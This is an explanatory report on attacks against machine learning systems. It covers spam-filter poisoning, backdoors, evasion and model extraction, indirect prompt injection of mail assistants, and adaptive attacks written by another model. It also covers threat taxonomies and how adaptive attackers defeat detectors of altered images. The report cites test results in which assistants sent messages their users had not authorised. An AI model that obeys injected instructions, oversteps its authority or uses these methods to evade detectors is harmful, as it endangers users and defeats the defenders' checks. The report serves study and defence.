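# Predicting and detecting attacks on machine learning systems

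## How learned systems are attacked, and why attacks are hard to foresee and spot

In machine learning, a program learns from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. Spam filters, face recognition and chatbots all use it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how such systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Spam filters were among its earliest subjects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks for the US standards agency NIST, dates early work on evading learned spam filters to 2004 and on corrupting their training to 2008.

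A learned filter has a life in two stages. In training, an algorithm works through messages that people have marked as spam or as legitimate and derives a way of telling them apart. In deployment, the finished model sorts mail it has never seen. SpamBayes, a free filter popular in the 2000s, is simple enough to follow by hand. It gives every word w a score:

score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

Here s(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h(w) the share of legitimate ones. A word that occurs in 30% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail scores 0.75. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message into one number between 0 and 1. By default, a message scoring up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything between as "unsure".

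Larger models go through the same two stages, but they learn millions or billions of numbers, called weights, instead of a table of word scores. Suppose the firm running the filter adds a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, and lets it summarise mail, search files and send replies. This turns the filter into a mail assistant. The assistant is an agent, a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions using tools.

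### Where an attacker can act

A spam filter that retrains on incoming mail lets outsiders influence its training data. *Poisoning* means tampering with training data or with the model to change what the system learns. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues trained the SpamBayes filter on spam stuffed with ordinary words (*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*). Those words picked up high spam scores, and the filter began to throw out legitimate mail. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made it useless. That 1% share makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because the messages were very long. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

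Attackers can also tamper with the model file, since many firms get their models from someone else. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. In an experiment reported in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023), a backdoored filter let through nearly all spam containing the trigger but still sorted other mail satisfactorily. Ordinary accuracy tests would give the filter's owner little reason to suspect a backdoor.

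Most attackers can change only the input, not the training data or the model file. *Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly, and the altered input is called an *adversarial example*. A spammer can evade a filter by adding innocent words to a message. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) cites an earlier finding that adding a fairly small number of words could get about half of the blocked spam through.

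Attackers can also use a model's outputs to reproduce all or part of it, which is called *model extraction*. The commercial email filter Proofpoint used to include its scores in the headers of the emails it handled. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US government's register of software flaws, anyone who collected those scores could build a copy of the filter and use it to craft emails that scored well. The attacker starts with *black-box access*, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. The copy then gives them something close to *white-box access*, which means they can see the model's internals.

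The assistant is also vulnerable to two other attacks. A *jailbreak* is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing a fraudulent email. In *indirect prompt injection*, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them against the user's interest. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve it. Anyone who knows the user's address can try the same on a mail assistant, and because the assistant has tools, it can act on the instructions as well as give a wrong answer.

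Which of these attacks matters depends on the attacker. A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For the assistant, it might describe an outsider who wants a contract from the user's files, knows which product the firm uses, and can send mail but sees only the replies. The threat model needs a separate entry for a dishonest supplier of the model. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, would also include what the attacker stands to gain relative to the cost, because a defence that makes an attack unprofitable succeeds even if the attack remains possible.

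### Predicting, detecting and mitigating

Prediction means describing an attack before anyone carries it out. Detection means noticing an attack, usually with a *detector*, which is any component that labels an input, output, action or model as suspicious. Mitigation means making an attack less likely to work, or less harmful if it does. A defender can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others.

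Some predictions of attacks are more specific than others. Nelson and colleagues restricted their attacker to messages that the filter would learn as spam, but noted that messages learned as legitimate might allow a stronger attack that puts spam into the inbox. Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defences, that spammers made at least four large attempts of this kind on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Researchers had described this class of attack nine years earlier, but nobody could have forecast the date, the accounts or the messages, and a defender needs some of those details to block anything. *Red teaming*, attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses, can supply concrete cases, but only those the testers think of.

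An attack can be detected even if nobody predicted it. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, fraudsters began to mine it on Google's cloud machines without paying. Bursztein admits that Google had not foreseen abuse on that scale, but a monitor for unusual behaviour detected it because mining uses a machine's resources in a different pattern from normal work. The fraudsters were targeting computing power, not a model, but the same kind of monitor can check requests to a model.

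Some mitigations work even if nobody predicts or detects the attack. David C relays a rule from an online discussion that when a language model processes material from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An assistant under this rule cannot send files while it reads a stranger's email, so an instruction hidden in the email achieves little. However, the assistant also cannot send a file when the stranger has a good reason to ask for one.

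### What differs from ordinary software

Conventional programs are also vulnerable to injection attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a badly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. The flaw is at a specific place in the code and can be fixed there. David C argues that a language model has no such place. The model receives a firm's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text fragments and predicts the next fragment. Developers can make a successful attack less likely by marking the email as data or by training the model to give their own instructions priority. Lists of forbidden phrases help less, because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

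"Never run the visitor's text" is also a complete rule that a tester can check, but nobody can write an equivalent rule for a mail assistant. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The assistant should act on the email if the claim is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false. The paper proves that when two situations look identical to an agent, any policy must act with the same probability in both, so any caution that stops the attack also stops the honest request. This applies only when the agent cannot check the claim. A digital signature or a question to the user would distinguish the two cases, and the proof does not show how often such a check is missing.

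The pair also ran two commercial-grade injection detectors from Meta on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed an authority that the user had not given. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the detectors scored 0.59 and 0.43. The test was hard because the detectors received only the emails, and whether a request was improper depended on the user's instructions to the assistant. The result is still a reason to doubt any detector that checks messages in isolation.

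A reviewer also cannot find the fault by reading the model. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed systems with millions of users, point out that good engineering splits a program into parts small enough for a person to think through their odd cases. In a learned system the smallest part is the model itself, and its behaviour lies in weights that do not read like code. Testers can try inputs, but they cannot list the ones that matter. When the filter receives a strange message, its operators may be unable to tell whether ordinary messages have changed or somebody is attacking.

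Repair is slow because retraining a model to fix one error also changes its behaviour on other inputs, and other programs may depend on the old behaviour. Evtimov and colleagues found systems that had to run old and new models side by side until the new one had processed enough data, and exploitable flaws often stayed open for long periods. They advised leaving the model alone and surrounding it with guards that engineers can update quickly. Many such guards are themselves models, with the same weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs comparable to those that cryptographers have for some schemes under stated conditions. Developers therefore adopt defences because they seem to work, and later attacks have broken many of them. Large conventional programs are also hard to read, though, and some of their bugs come and go unpredictably,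 so the contrast with ordinary software should not be overstated.

Complexity makes this worse mainly where components interact. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues attacked, the weakness was often in the code that combined several models' outputs, so better models would not have removed it. If one model lets an invalid input through, the next receives data unlike anything in its training data. More components can also help the defender. For example, Gmail combines a record of each sender's reputation with several different classifiers, and spam has to get past them all.

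Autonomy increases the damage an attack can do. At worst, a filter misplaces a message, while an assistant with tools gives an attacker whatever direct access to those tools would give. Autonomy also leaves the model to make decisions that a person used to make. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave assistants 100 email threads, none containing a deception, that each mixed a request the user had authorised with an outside message the user had not authorised. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. An explicit instruction that outside mail needed the user's approval cut the rate to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

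### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. The detector catches 99% of attacks, and its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, is 1%. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones from the 999,900 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true.

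For half the alarms to be true, false alarms would have to fall to 99. That requires a false positive rate of 99 / 999,900, or about 0.0099%. This is one error in 10,100 harmless requests, roughly a hundredth of the earlier rate.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.0099% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
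| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector has a low false alarm rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that left ten records each. With a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of alarms would be true if the detector caught every intrusion record, and 58% would be true if it caught only 70% of them. The share of true alarms therefore depended mainly on the false alarm rate. He doubted that detectors could reach such a low rate and still catch enough intrusions, because a detector set to flag less also misses more. He also expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore them all.

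How much trouble the false alarms cause depends on what follows an alarm. People cannot read 10,000 of them carefully, but a slower automatic check can process them all, and 1% of the items it checks are attacks, compared with 0.01% in the original stream. A second detector that is as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes would leave 98 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Real detectors tend to share some of their mistakes, which makes the gain smaller.

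### Attackers who try again

The 99% in this example is an average over a given set of attacks, but an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance passes 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at about 300.

Treating attack attempts as independent is a poor assumption, because attackers learn. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces, while a *static test* reuses a fixed list of old attacks. The two can give very different values for the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian sent a fixed set of emails to an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and under 1% of them got it to send a message without authorisation. They then had a second instance of the same model write the attacks.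 This attacker could read the assistant's instructions and revise its emails over up to 15 rounds in each of three parallel runs. It succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios. Its first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so knowledge of the target mattered more than persistence. Persistence alone can fail completely. Willison (2026) relays a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant.

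Repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to detect. Evtimov and colleagues seldom broke a system at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of it, and they recommend cutting off anyone who sends several bad inputs in a row. In the example, 69 attacks from one account would set off about 68 alarms, while 69 harmless requests would on average set off fewer than one. Counting alarms by account therefore offsets much of the difficulty caused by attacks being rare. Attackers can avoid this by rehearsing on a copy or a similar model, where the defender can't see their attempts. The best emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts. If the 68 alarms came from 68 accounts, they would be hard to tell from the 9,999 false alarms. Bursztein reports that attackers buy these accounts on black markets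 that limits of this kind helped to create.

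## Threat taxonomies tested as forecasts

A firm that wants to know which attacks to expect on its mail assistant would normally start from a published list. Three are widely used. The US standards agency NIST publishes a classification of attacks. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps a catalogue of attackers' methods called ATLAS. OWASP, a foundation for software security, ranks the ten worst risks for applications built on language models and has a second top ten for agents. Firms use these lists as forecasts when they decide which attacks to test for, although none of the three bodies intended them that way. The lists now have enough dated editions to check how well they work as forecasts.

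### The NIST classification

Vassilev and colleagues published the current edition, NIST AI 100-2e2025, in March 2025. They sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The type of system is either predictive, which assigns a label or a number to an input as a spam filter does, or generative, which produces new content such as text or images. The stage is either training or deployment. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box access, and "gray-box" covers everything between, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights.

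An attacker of a predictive system can have six capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model, the inputs it receives once deployed, and the source code. The fifth is query access, the ability to send inputs and read the answers. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, because the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. For generative systems there are four capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, query access, and "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it works.

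The main headings of a numbered index are the attacker's goals. Each attack's identifier begins with NISTAML and is shortened here to its last digits.

| Class | What the attacker brings about | Some numbered entries |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | The system becomes slow or useless | Data poisoning (.013); energy-latency attacks, which make a model compute as much as possible (.014) |
| Integrity (.02) | The system gives wrong outputs that suit the attacker | Evasion (.022); backdoor poisoning (.023) |
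| Privacy (.03) | Information leaks about the training data, the model or its users | Model extraction (.031); membership inference, which reveals whether a record was in the training data (.033) |
| Misuse (.04) | A user gets round the restrictions that the system's owner has set | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply chain (.05) | A supplier passes on a component that someone has tampered with | Model poisoning (.051) |

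Misuse applies only to generative systems. A language model may have dangerous abilities that its owner wants to restrict, but a spam filter has none.

The supply chain fits awkwardly among the other classes because it is a route for attacks, while the others are goals. Someone who ships a tampered model still wants it to fail, misclassify or leak. Model poisoning therefore has three numbers, one each under availability, integrity and supply chain, while indirect prompt injection has the same number, .015, wherever it occurs. Two numbers in the text, .016 and .017, are missing from the index, and the generative half of the index also omits model extraction. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the edition by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the page where the index begins. These faults matter mainly to anyone who wants to tag incidents by number and count them.

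### One attack in three lists

Suppose an outsider wants a contract from a user's files and sends an email with a hidden instruction for the user's AI assistant to forward the contract. Under the NIST scheme, the system is generative because the assistant produces text. The stage is deployment because the outsider doesn't interfere with training. The goal is a privacy compromise because the contract is confidential. The capability is resource control because the outsider wrote an email that the assistant reads as part of its work. The outsider sees only the assistant's replies but knows which product the user's firm uses, so the attacker's knowledge is slightly better than black-box.

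These answers place the attack under indirect prompt injection (.015) and, within the privacy class, under "compromising connected resources" (.039). Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the latter entry with almost the same case, a model in an email client that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. If the hidden instruction were to write a false summary instead, the attack would be an integrity violation, and if it were to perform an endless task, it would be an attack on availability. All three attacks would still be classified as .015, so a record with only that number shows how the attacker got in but not what the attacker wanted.

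ATLAS describes the same attack as a sequence of steps. Its two main kinds of entry are *tactics*, which are an attacker's goals at each point in an operation, and *techniques*, which are ways of achieving those goals. The current release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), has 16 tactics. The outsider might begin with Reconnaissance, by reading the firm's technical blog to learn which assistant it uses. Next comes AI Attack Staging, which could mean testing the email on a similar model. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this work offline, where it is hard to prevent. Delivering the email is Initial Access, and getting the contract out of the firm is Exfiltration. A sequence has an advantage over a single label for defenders, because each step is a separate chance to notice or stop the attack.

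The attack falls under at least three headings in OWASP's list. The email is a prompt injection, ranked first. The leak of the contract is a "sensitive information disclosure", ranked second. The assistant's freedom to send files without asking is "excessive agency", ranked third. Anyone who counts incidents under these headings has to choose which one to use, and the totals depend on that choice.

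The three lists also differ in how they select attacks. NIST surveys research papers. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a reference page for security staff, every ATLAS technique is based on published research or a documented incident. OWASP's ranking comes mainly from a vote among practitioners. The first two lists therefore cannot include an attack that nobody has yet published or experienced, but OWASP's voters can in principle rank a danger that has not yet caused harm.

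### When each list took in new attacks

NIST's editions are the easiest to compare. The agency circulated a first draft in October 2019 and replaced it in March 2023. In the new draft, Vassilev and colleagues used four axes and did not separate predictive from generative systems. Their three main types of attack were evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. They mentioned prompt injection in the closing discussion, writing that such attacks had "emerged as effective ways to trigger bad behaviour" in chatbots. In the January 2024 edition, they added system type (predictive or generative) as a fifth axis, along with sections on the supply chain and on direct and indirect prompt injection. The 2025 edition was the first with a section on agents.

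The table compares these dates with those of the first public demonstrations. "First" is approximate, since people may have found some of these attacks earlier without disclosing them.

| Attack | First public demonstration | NIST | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain: a tampered model passed on to others | 2017 | Among poisoning attacks in the 2023 draft; own section January 2024 | 2023 |
| Misuse: users talk a chatbot out of its restrictions | Late 2022 | Under direct prompt injection January 2024; own class March 2025 | 2023, as part of prompt injection |
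| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | January 2024 | 2023, as part of prompt injection |
| Hijacking an agent that has tools | 2023 | Own section March 2025 | 2023, as part of excessive agency; own list December 2025 |

In every row the demonstration came first. OWASP was quickest to add the attacks on language models, since it started its list in 2023 in response to them. NIST took about eleven months to add indirect prompt injection and about two years to add a section on agents. ATLAS took even longer to cover agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that ATLAS added techniques for agentic AI, developed with the security company Zenity, in September 2025. Zenity counts 14 of them, including sub-techniques, and calls them the first in ATLAS to focus on agents. OWASP published its separate agent list on December 9, 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM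 and Agentic AI*. The list covers dangers such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory.

A delay of a year or two is respectable for a standards body, but it does harm when attackers move faster than the committees. For a firm that deployed a mail assistant in mid-2023, the newest NIST text was a draft with only a few lines on prompt injection.

The comparison is a little unfair to that draft, because its closing pages contain something like a forecast. Vassilev and colleagues warned that attacks might "maliciously change the subject of the conversation for the unsuspecting user", that the harm would go beyond what the field then considered, and that adversaries would pursue such weaknesses as chatbots spread. This is recognisably the danger of indirect prompt injection, where the user is the victim. The draft dates from March 2023, about two weeks after researchers had shown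 the attack in practice, so it hardly predicted the method. It also placed the weakness in a separate "dialog component" that works out what the user wants, whereas in assistants built on large language models, the same model usually does that job and writes the answer. The warning was broadly right, but a reader could not have built a test from it.

One could try to predict new attacks by looking for combinations of the taxonomy's axes with no known attack, as chemists once looked for gaps in the periodic table. For predictive systems, two stages, three goals, six capabilities and three levels of knowledge give 108 combinations. For generative systems, two stages, four goals, four capabilities and three levels of knowledge give 96. NIST's index has 23 distinct entry numbers. Subtracting these from the combinations would not give the number of undiscovered attacks, because one entry can cover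 many combinations and many combinations make no sense, such as altering a deployed model's inputs during training. The taxonomy provides no way to tell an impossible attack from one that nobody has tried.

The grid also fails when an axis lacks a value that a new attack needs. The 2023 draft had no half on generative AI, so it left out resource control, the capability on which indirect prompt injection depends. Although the older scheme arguably already allowed for a planted email as an input under the attacker's control, by 2023 developers had begun to give models private files and the ability to send messages. Anyone hoping to predict the attack had to watch what firms were building rather than survey attack papers.

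### What NIST says about its own limits

Vassilev and colleagues describe their 2025 edition as a categorisation of common attacks, not an exhaustive survey. They report that the preprint server arXiv held more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning from between 2021 and July 2024. The 2023 draft gave a figure of more than 5,000 for 2021 and 2022. No committee can read papers at that rate, and most of them do not describe new kinds of attack.

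Vassilev and colleagues also acknowledge that most defences have been tested but not proven to work. They argue that a defence has to hold against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, so its inventors should try to break it themselves. This takes time, and many skip it. Papers also use different assumptions and methods, so their results often can't be compared. Detecting adversarial examples is, in theory, as hard as classifying them correctly.

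For language models, Vassilev and colleagues cite a more general result, a proof that if a model has any chance of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompts will bring it out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it does not eliminate those prompts. The proof does not establish how long they are or how hard they are to find, which may matter more to an attacker with limited resources. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge the importance of difficulty when they defend testing before release, which can close many routes of attack and make the rest require more effort than some attackers will make.

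NIST's taxonomy is also limited to attacks that exploit the way a system learns from data, and leaves ordinary break-ins to other guides. The January 2024 edition had a section on "deserialization", in which an attacker hides conventional malicious code in a model file and the code runs when somebody loads it. The 2025 edition has no such section, and its stated scope for supply-chain attacks includes only those that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. This keeps the taxonomy tidy, but a firm that downloads a model from a stranger needs to worry about both kinds of tampering, and malicious code is the simpler kind to write.

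### Recorded incidents against expert opinion

Until 2026, nobody had checked any of these lists against a large body of incidents. OWASP (2026) did so for the third edition of its language-model list, published in early August. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, describes the method. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail to classify. It then combined the incidents with the practitioners' vote, giving the vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter.

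Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk in OWASP's top ten, as they had in both earlier editions, but on incidents alone it would not have made the list. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams "fight injection hard" and so fewer successful attacks reach a public database (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

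That may be right, but it can't be established from the figures alone. The count would also be low if attackers had found easier methods, or if victims failed to notice that an email had steered their assistant. The databases mostly record flaws in products, so a successful injection against one firm's private assistant may never be entered. The people classifying the incidents may also have filed some injections under their consequences, such as leaked data or excessive agency. To choose between these explanations, OWASP would need records of failed attempts as well as successful ones. If defences are stopping a large number of injections, the logs of mature security teams should contain many failed attempts.

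Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which kept second place. If both ranked it second, its average rank is 2. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh or lower in the incidents, so with the published weights of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the incidents, its average rank is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A weighted average of ranks would therefore have put prompt injection below sensitive information disclosure, not first. OWASP must have either combined something other than ranks, such as scores, or adjusted the result by judgement.

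Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incident data. It ended up seventh, two places higher than in 2025. OWASP argues that a wrong answer does more damage when an agent acts on it. However, most such errors occur without an attacker. A list of risks can reasonably include them, but a firm that uses the list to predict attacks has to remove them first.

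Expert judgement did best on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third with support from both votes and incidents. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity says that expert opinion and recorded incidents agree most clearly on this category. His company sells security for agents, so he has an interest in the finding, but the incidents came from public databases. Even this success is hard to score as a forecast, because the practitioners voted in 2026, when agents were already causing trouble, and may have been reporting what they had just seen. A fairer test would compare the 2026 vote with the incidents of 2027.

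In February 2026, MITRE published a smaller-scale analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks without continuous human supervision (MITRE, 2026). MITRE took incidents reported by security researchers, broke each into ATLAS techniques, and looked for "chokepoints", the techniques that several attacks relied on. Blocking a chokepoint would disrupt more than one attack. ATLAS also grades every technique by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting, and "Demonstrated" and "Realized" mean the evidence is stronger. Downloading public models and datasets to prepare an attack is graded Realized, but studying a target's published papers is only Feasible, probably because reading leaves no trace.

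The growth of ATLAS shows roughly how fast such lists go out of date. It launched under its present name in June 2021, when MITRE (2021) listed 30 techniques and 13 case studies. By September 2025 it had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 and 42 for November of that year, an increase of more than a quarter in about two months. Part of that increase reflects the editors' attention to agents rather than a burst of new attacks. Later counts are difficult to compare. The training body EC-Council gives 170 techniques and 57 case studies for 2026, but the larger figure probably includes sub-techniques, of which there were already 56 in November.

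### Do researchers study the attacks that happen?

Some practitioners think the problems with threat taxonomies start with the attacks that researchers choose to study. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made this case in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023). Many research attacks find the most effective alteration to an input by using gradients, which measure how a model's output would change with each small change to that input. This requires white-box access or a good substitute for it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers get past learned systems with much simpler tactics, and that security staff have therefore given little priority to the defences in the research literature.

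Their evidence consists of three real-world case studies and a review of papers on the subject at leading security conferences. In one case, they found that phishing pages aimed at a commercial detector used simple tricks, such as altered company logos, rather than the optimised images a researcher might have expected. They conclude from the review that threat models are often vague and seldom account for the attacker's costs. They want researchers to state what an attacker can do and what it would cost.

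Three cases cannot establish what attackers do in general, and because these are all attacks that somebody noticed, they are less likely to include careful attackers with subtle methods. Other evidence supports the same pattern, however. The spammers who misreported spam to Gmail needed many accounts but no mathematics. Researchers had anticipated that class of attack, and their taxonomy correctly identified the goal and the point of entry. They were wrong only if they expected the attackers to be sophisticated.

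NIST's taxonomy now reflects some of the criticism, and Hyrum Anderson co-wrote both the critique and the taxonomy's last two editions. Vassilev and colleagues cite the critique in support of defending the whole system, including its software, networks and storage. They also call black-box attacks the most practical kind. They study white-box attackers because a defender should know how a system fares in the worst case. An engineer can likewise calculate whether a bridge would survive a once-in-a-century flood without predicting one for next year. On this view, the objection applies to readers who mistake a worst case for a typical one, and to papers that encourage the mistake.

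Language models have also weakened the contrast between clever research attacks and crude real ones. Anyone who can write a persuasive email can attempt a prompt injection, and attacks can now be automated without gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method in which one model writes attacks on another and a third judges the results, using only ordinary query access. Attackers may become much more capable than those in the 2023 case studies without using gradients.

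Defenders of the taxonomies can also answer that forecasting was never their main use. Vassilev and colleagues say they want to give later standards and practice guides a common language. An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list links its ten risks to nine other schemes, including ATLAS, so a firm that has tested for a risk under one scheme can find the matching entries in another. MITRE (2026) has begun turning ATLAS entries into scripts that imitate attacks so that firms can test their own systems, starting with prompt injection against company chatbots. The OpenClaw investigation also needed a shared vocabulary, since nobody can find a technique common to several incidents if the reports use different names for it.

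Besides these uses, taxonomies can make forecasts easier to check, because a prediction and an incident need a shared name before anyone can match them. The names in different taxonomies do not yet correspond well enough for that. The stolen contract has two numbers in one scheme, four or more steps in another and three ranks in the third. How an analyst translates between them affects what the incident counts appear to show.

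## Altered images and the detectors that failed to catch them

The best-studied form of evasion is in image recognition. An attacker changes a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but a classifier that labelled it a cat now labels it a truck. Researchers partly foresaw the attack, since they already knew how to evade spam filters, but few expected such tiny changes to be enough. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that Szegedy and colleagues, who found the effect in image classifiers, described it as counterintuitive.

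### How a small change flips an answer

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set, holds 60,000 small images of ten kinds of object. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly let the attacker change each value by at most 8, a limit written as 8/255, which is about 3% of the full range.

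A linear classifier shows why so little is enough. Suppose it scales each value to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the products. A positive total means "cat" and a negative one "dog". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain image scores +0.5. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight and raises each value that has a negative one, always by 8/255. Every change pushes the total down:

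fall in score = 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

The new score is −0.46, so the answer is now "dog". A change of just over 4/255 would have been enough. Random noise of the same size as the attack typically moves the score by only about 0.017, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. So a classifier can handle grainy photos well and still fail against an attacker. The attack also depends on the large number of inputs. With ten values instead of 3,072, it would lower the score by only 0.003.

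Neural networks, the many-layered models used for image recognition, behave almost linearly over small changes to their input. An attacker can therefore use the gradient in place of a linear model's weights to find which direction to move each pixel value. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the full amount the bound allows in one step. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing any value that exceeds the bound back within it.

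In symbols, the attacker looks for a change δ to an image x with the correct label y:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every value i

Here f is the classifier and L, the loss, measures how wrong its answer is. An attacker can also fix the wrong answer in advance and look for the smallest change that produces it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used this version:

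minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the altered image x′ and the original. The second term is large while another class scores higher than the attacker's chosen class, and it falls as the chosen class takes the lead. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. The attack program searches for a value of c large enough to change the classifier's answer but small enough to keep the alteration from becoming visible.

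The bound of 8/255 is a conventional stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and it is useful because it gives every defence the same test. Real attackers need not stay within it, and the phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined had visibly altered logos.

### Ten detectors against an attacker who knows them

By 2017 researchers had largely failed to make networks label altered images correctly, and several groups tried to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

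They considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one with white-box access to it, and one who knows its type and how it was trained but must build a copy from other data. In the table, "principal components" are the directions along which a set of images varies, ordered from most variation to least. "Larger" compares the average change the attacker needed with the change needed against an undefended network.

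| What the detector relied on | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| An extra class for altered images | Caught 98.5% on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant 40% false positives | Always succeeded; change 10% larger on MNIST |
| A second network that sorts altered from natural images | Caught 98% on MNIST; as poor as the extra class on CIFAR-10 | Always succeeded; change 13% larger on MNIST |
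| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false positives | Evaded it; change 34% larger but still invisible |
| Unusual use of minor principal components | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded it by leaving those components alone |
| Discarding all but the main principal components | Not reported | Needed a smaller change than against almost any ordinary image network |
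| Principal components of the inner layers | False positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 | No adaptation needed |
| A statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Missed sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | No adaptation needed |
| How typical the last inner layer's values were | Worked on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Evaded it on MNIST; change 86% larger and starting to show |
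| Disagreement between randomised runs of the network | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time; change 80% larger on MNIST, about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring the image first | Undid 80% of the weakest alterations | No larger change needed |

The informed attacks all treat the detector as part of the target. To defeat the second network, Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and detector into one function with eleven classes, in which the eleventh scores highest exactly when the detector flags the image. They then ran their usual attack on this function, aiming for one of the other ten classes, so any image that succeeded had fooled both networks. Blurring was even easier to handle, because averaging neighbouring pixels is equivalent to adding a layer at the front of the network.

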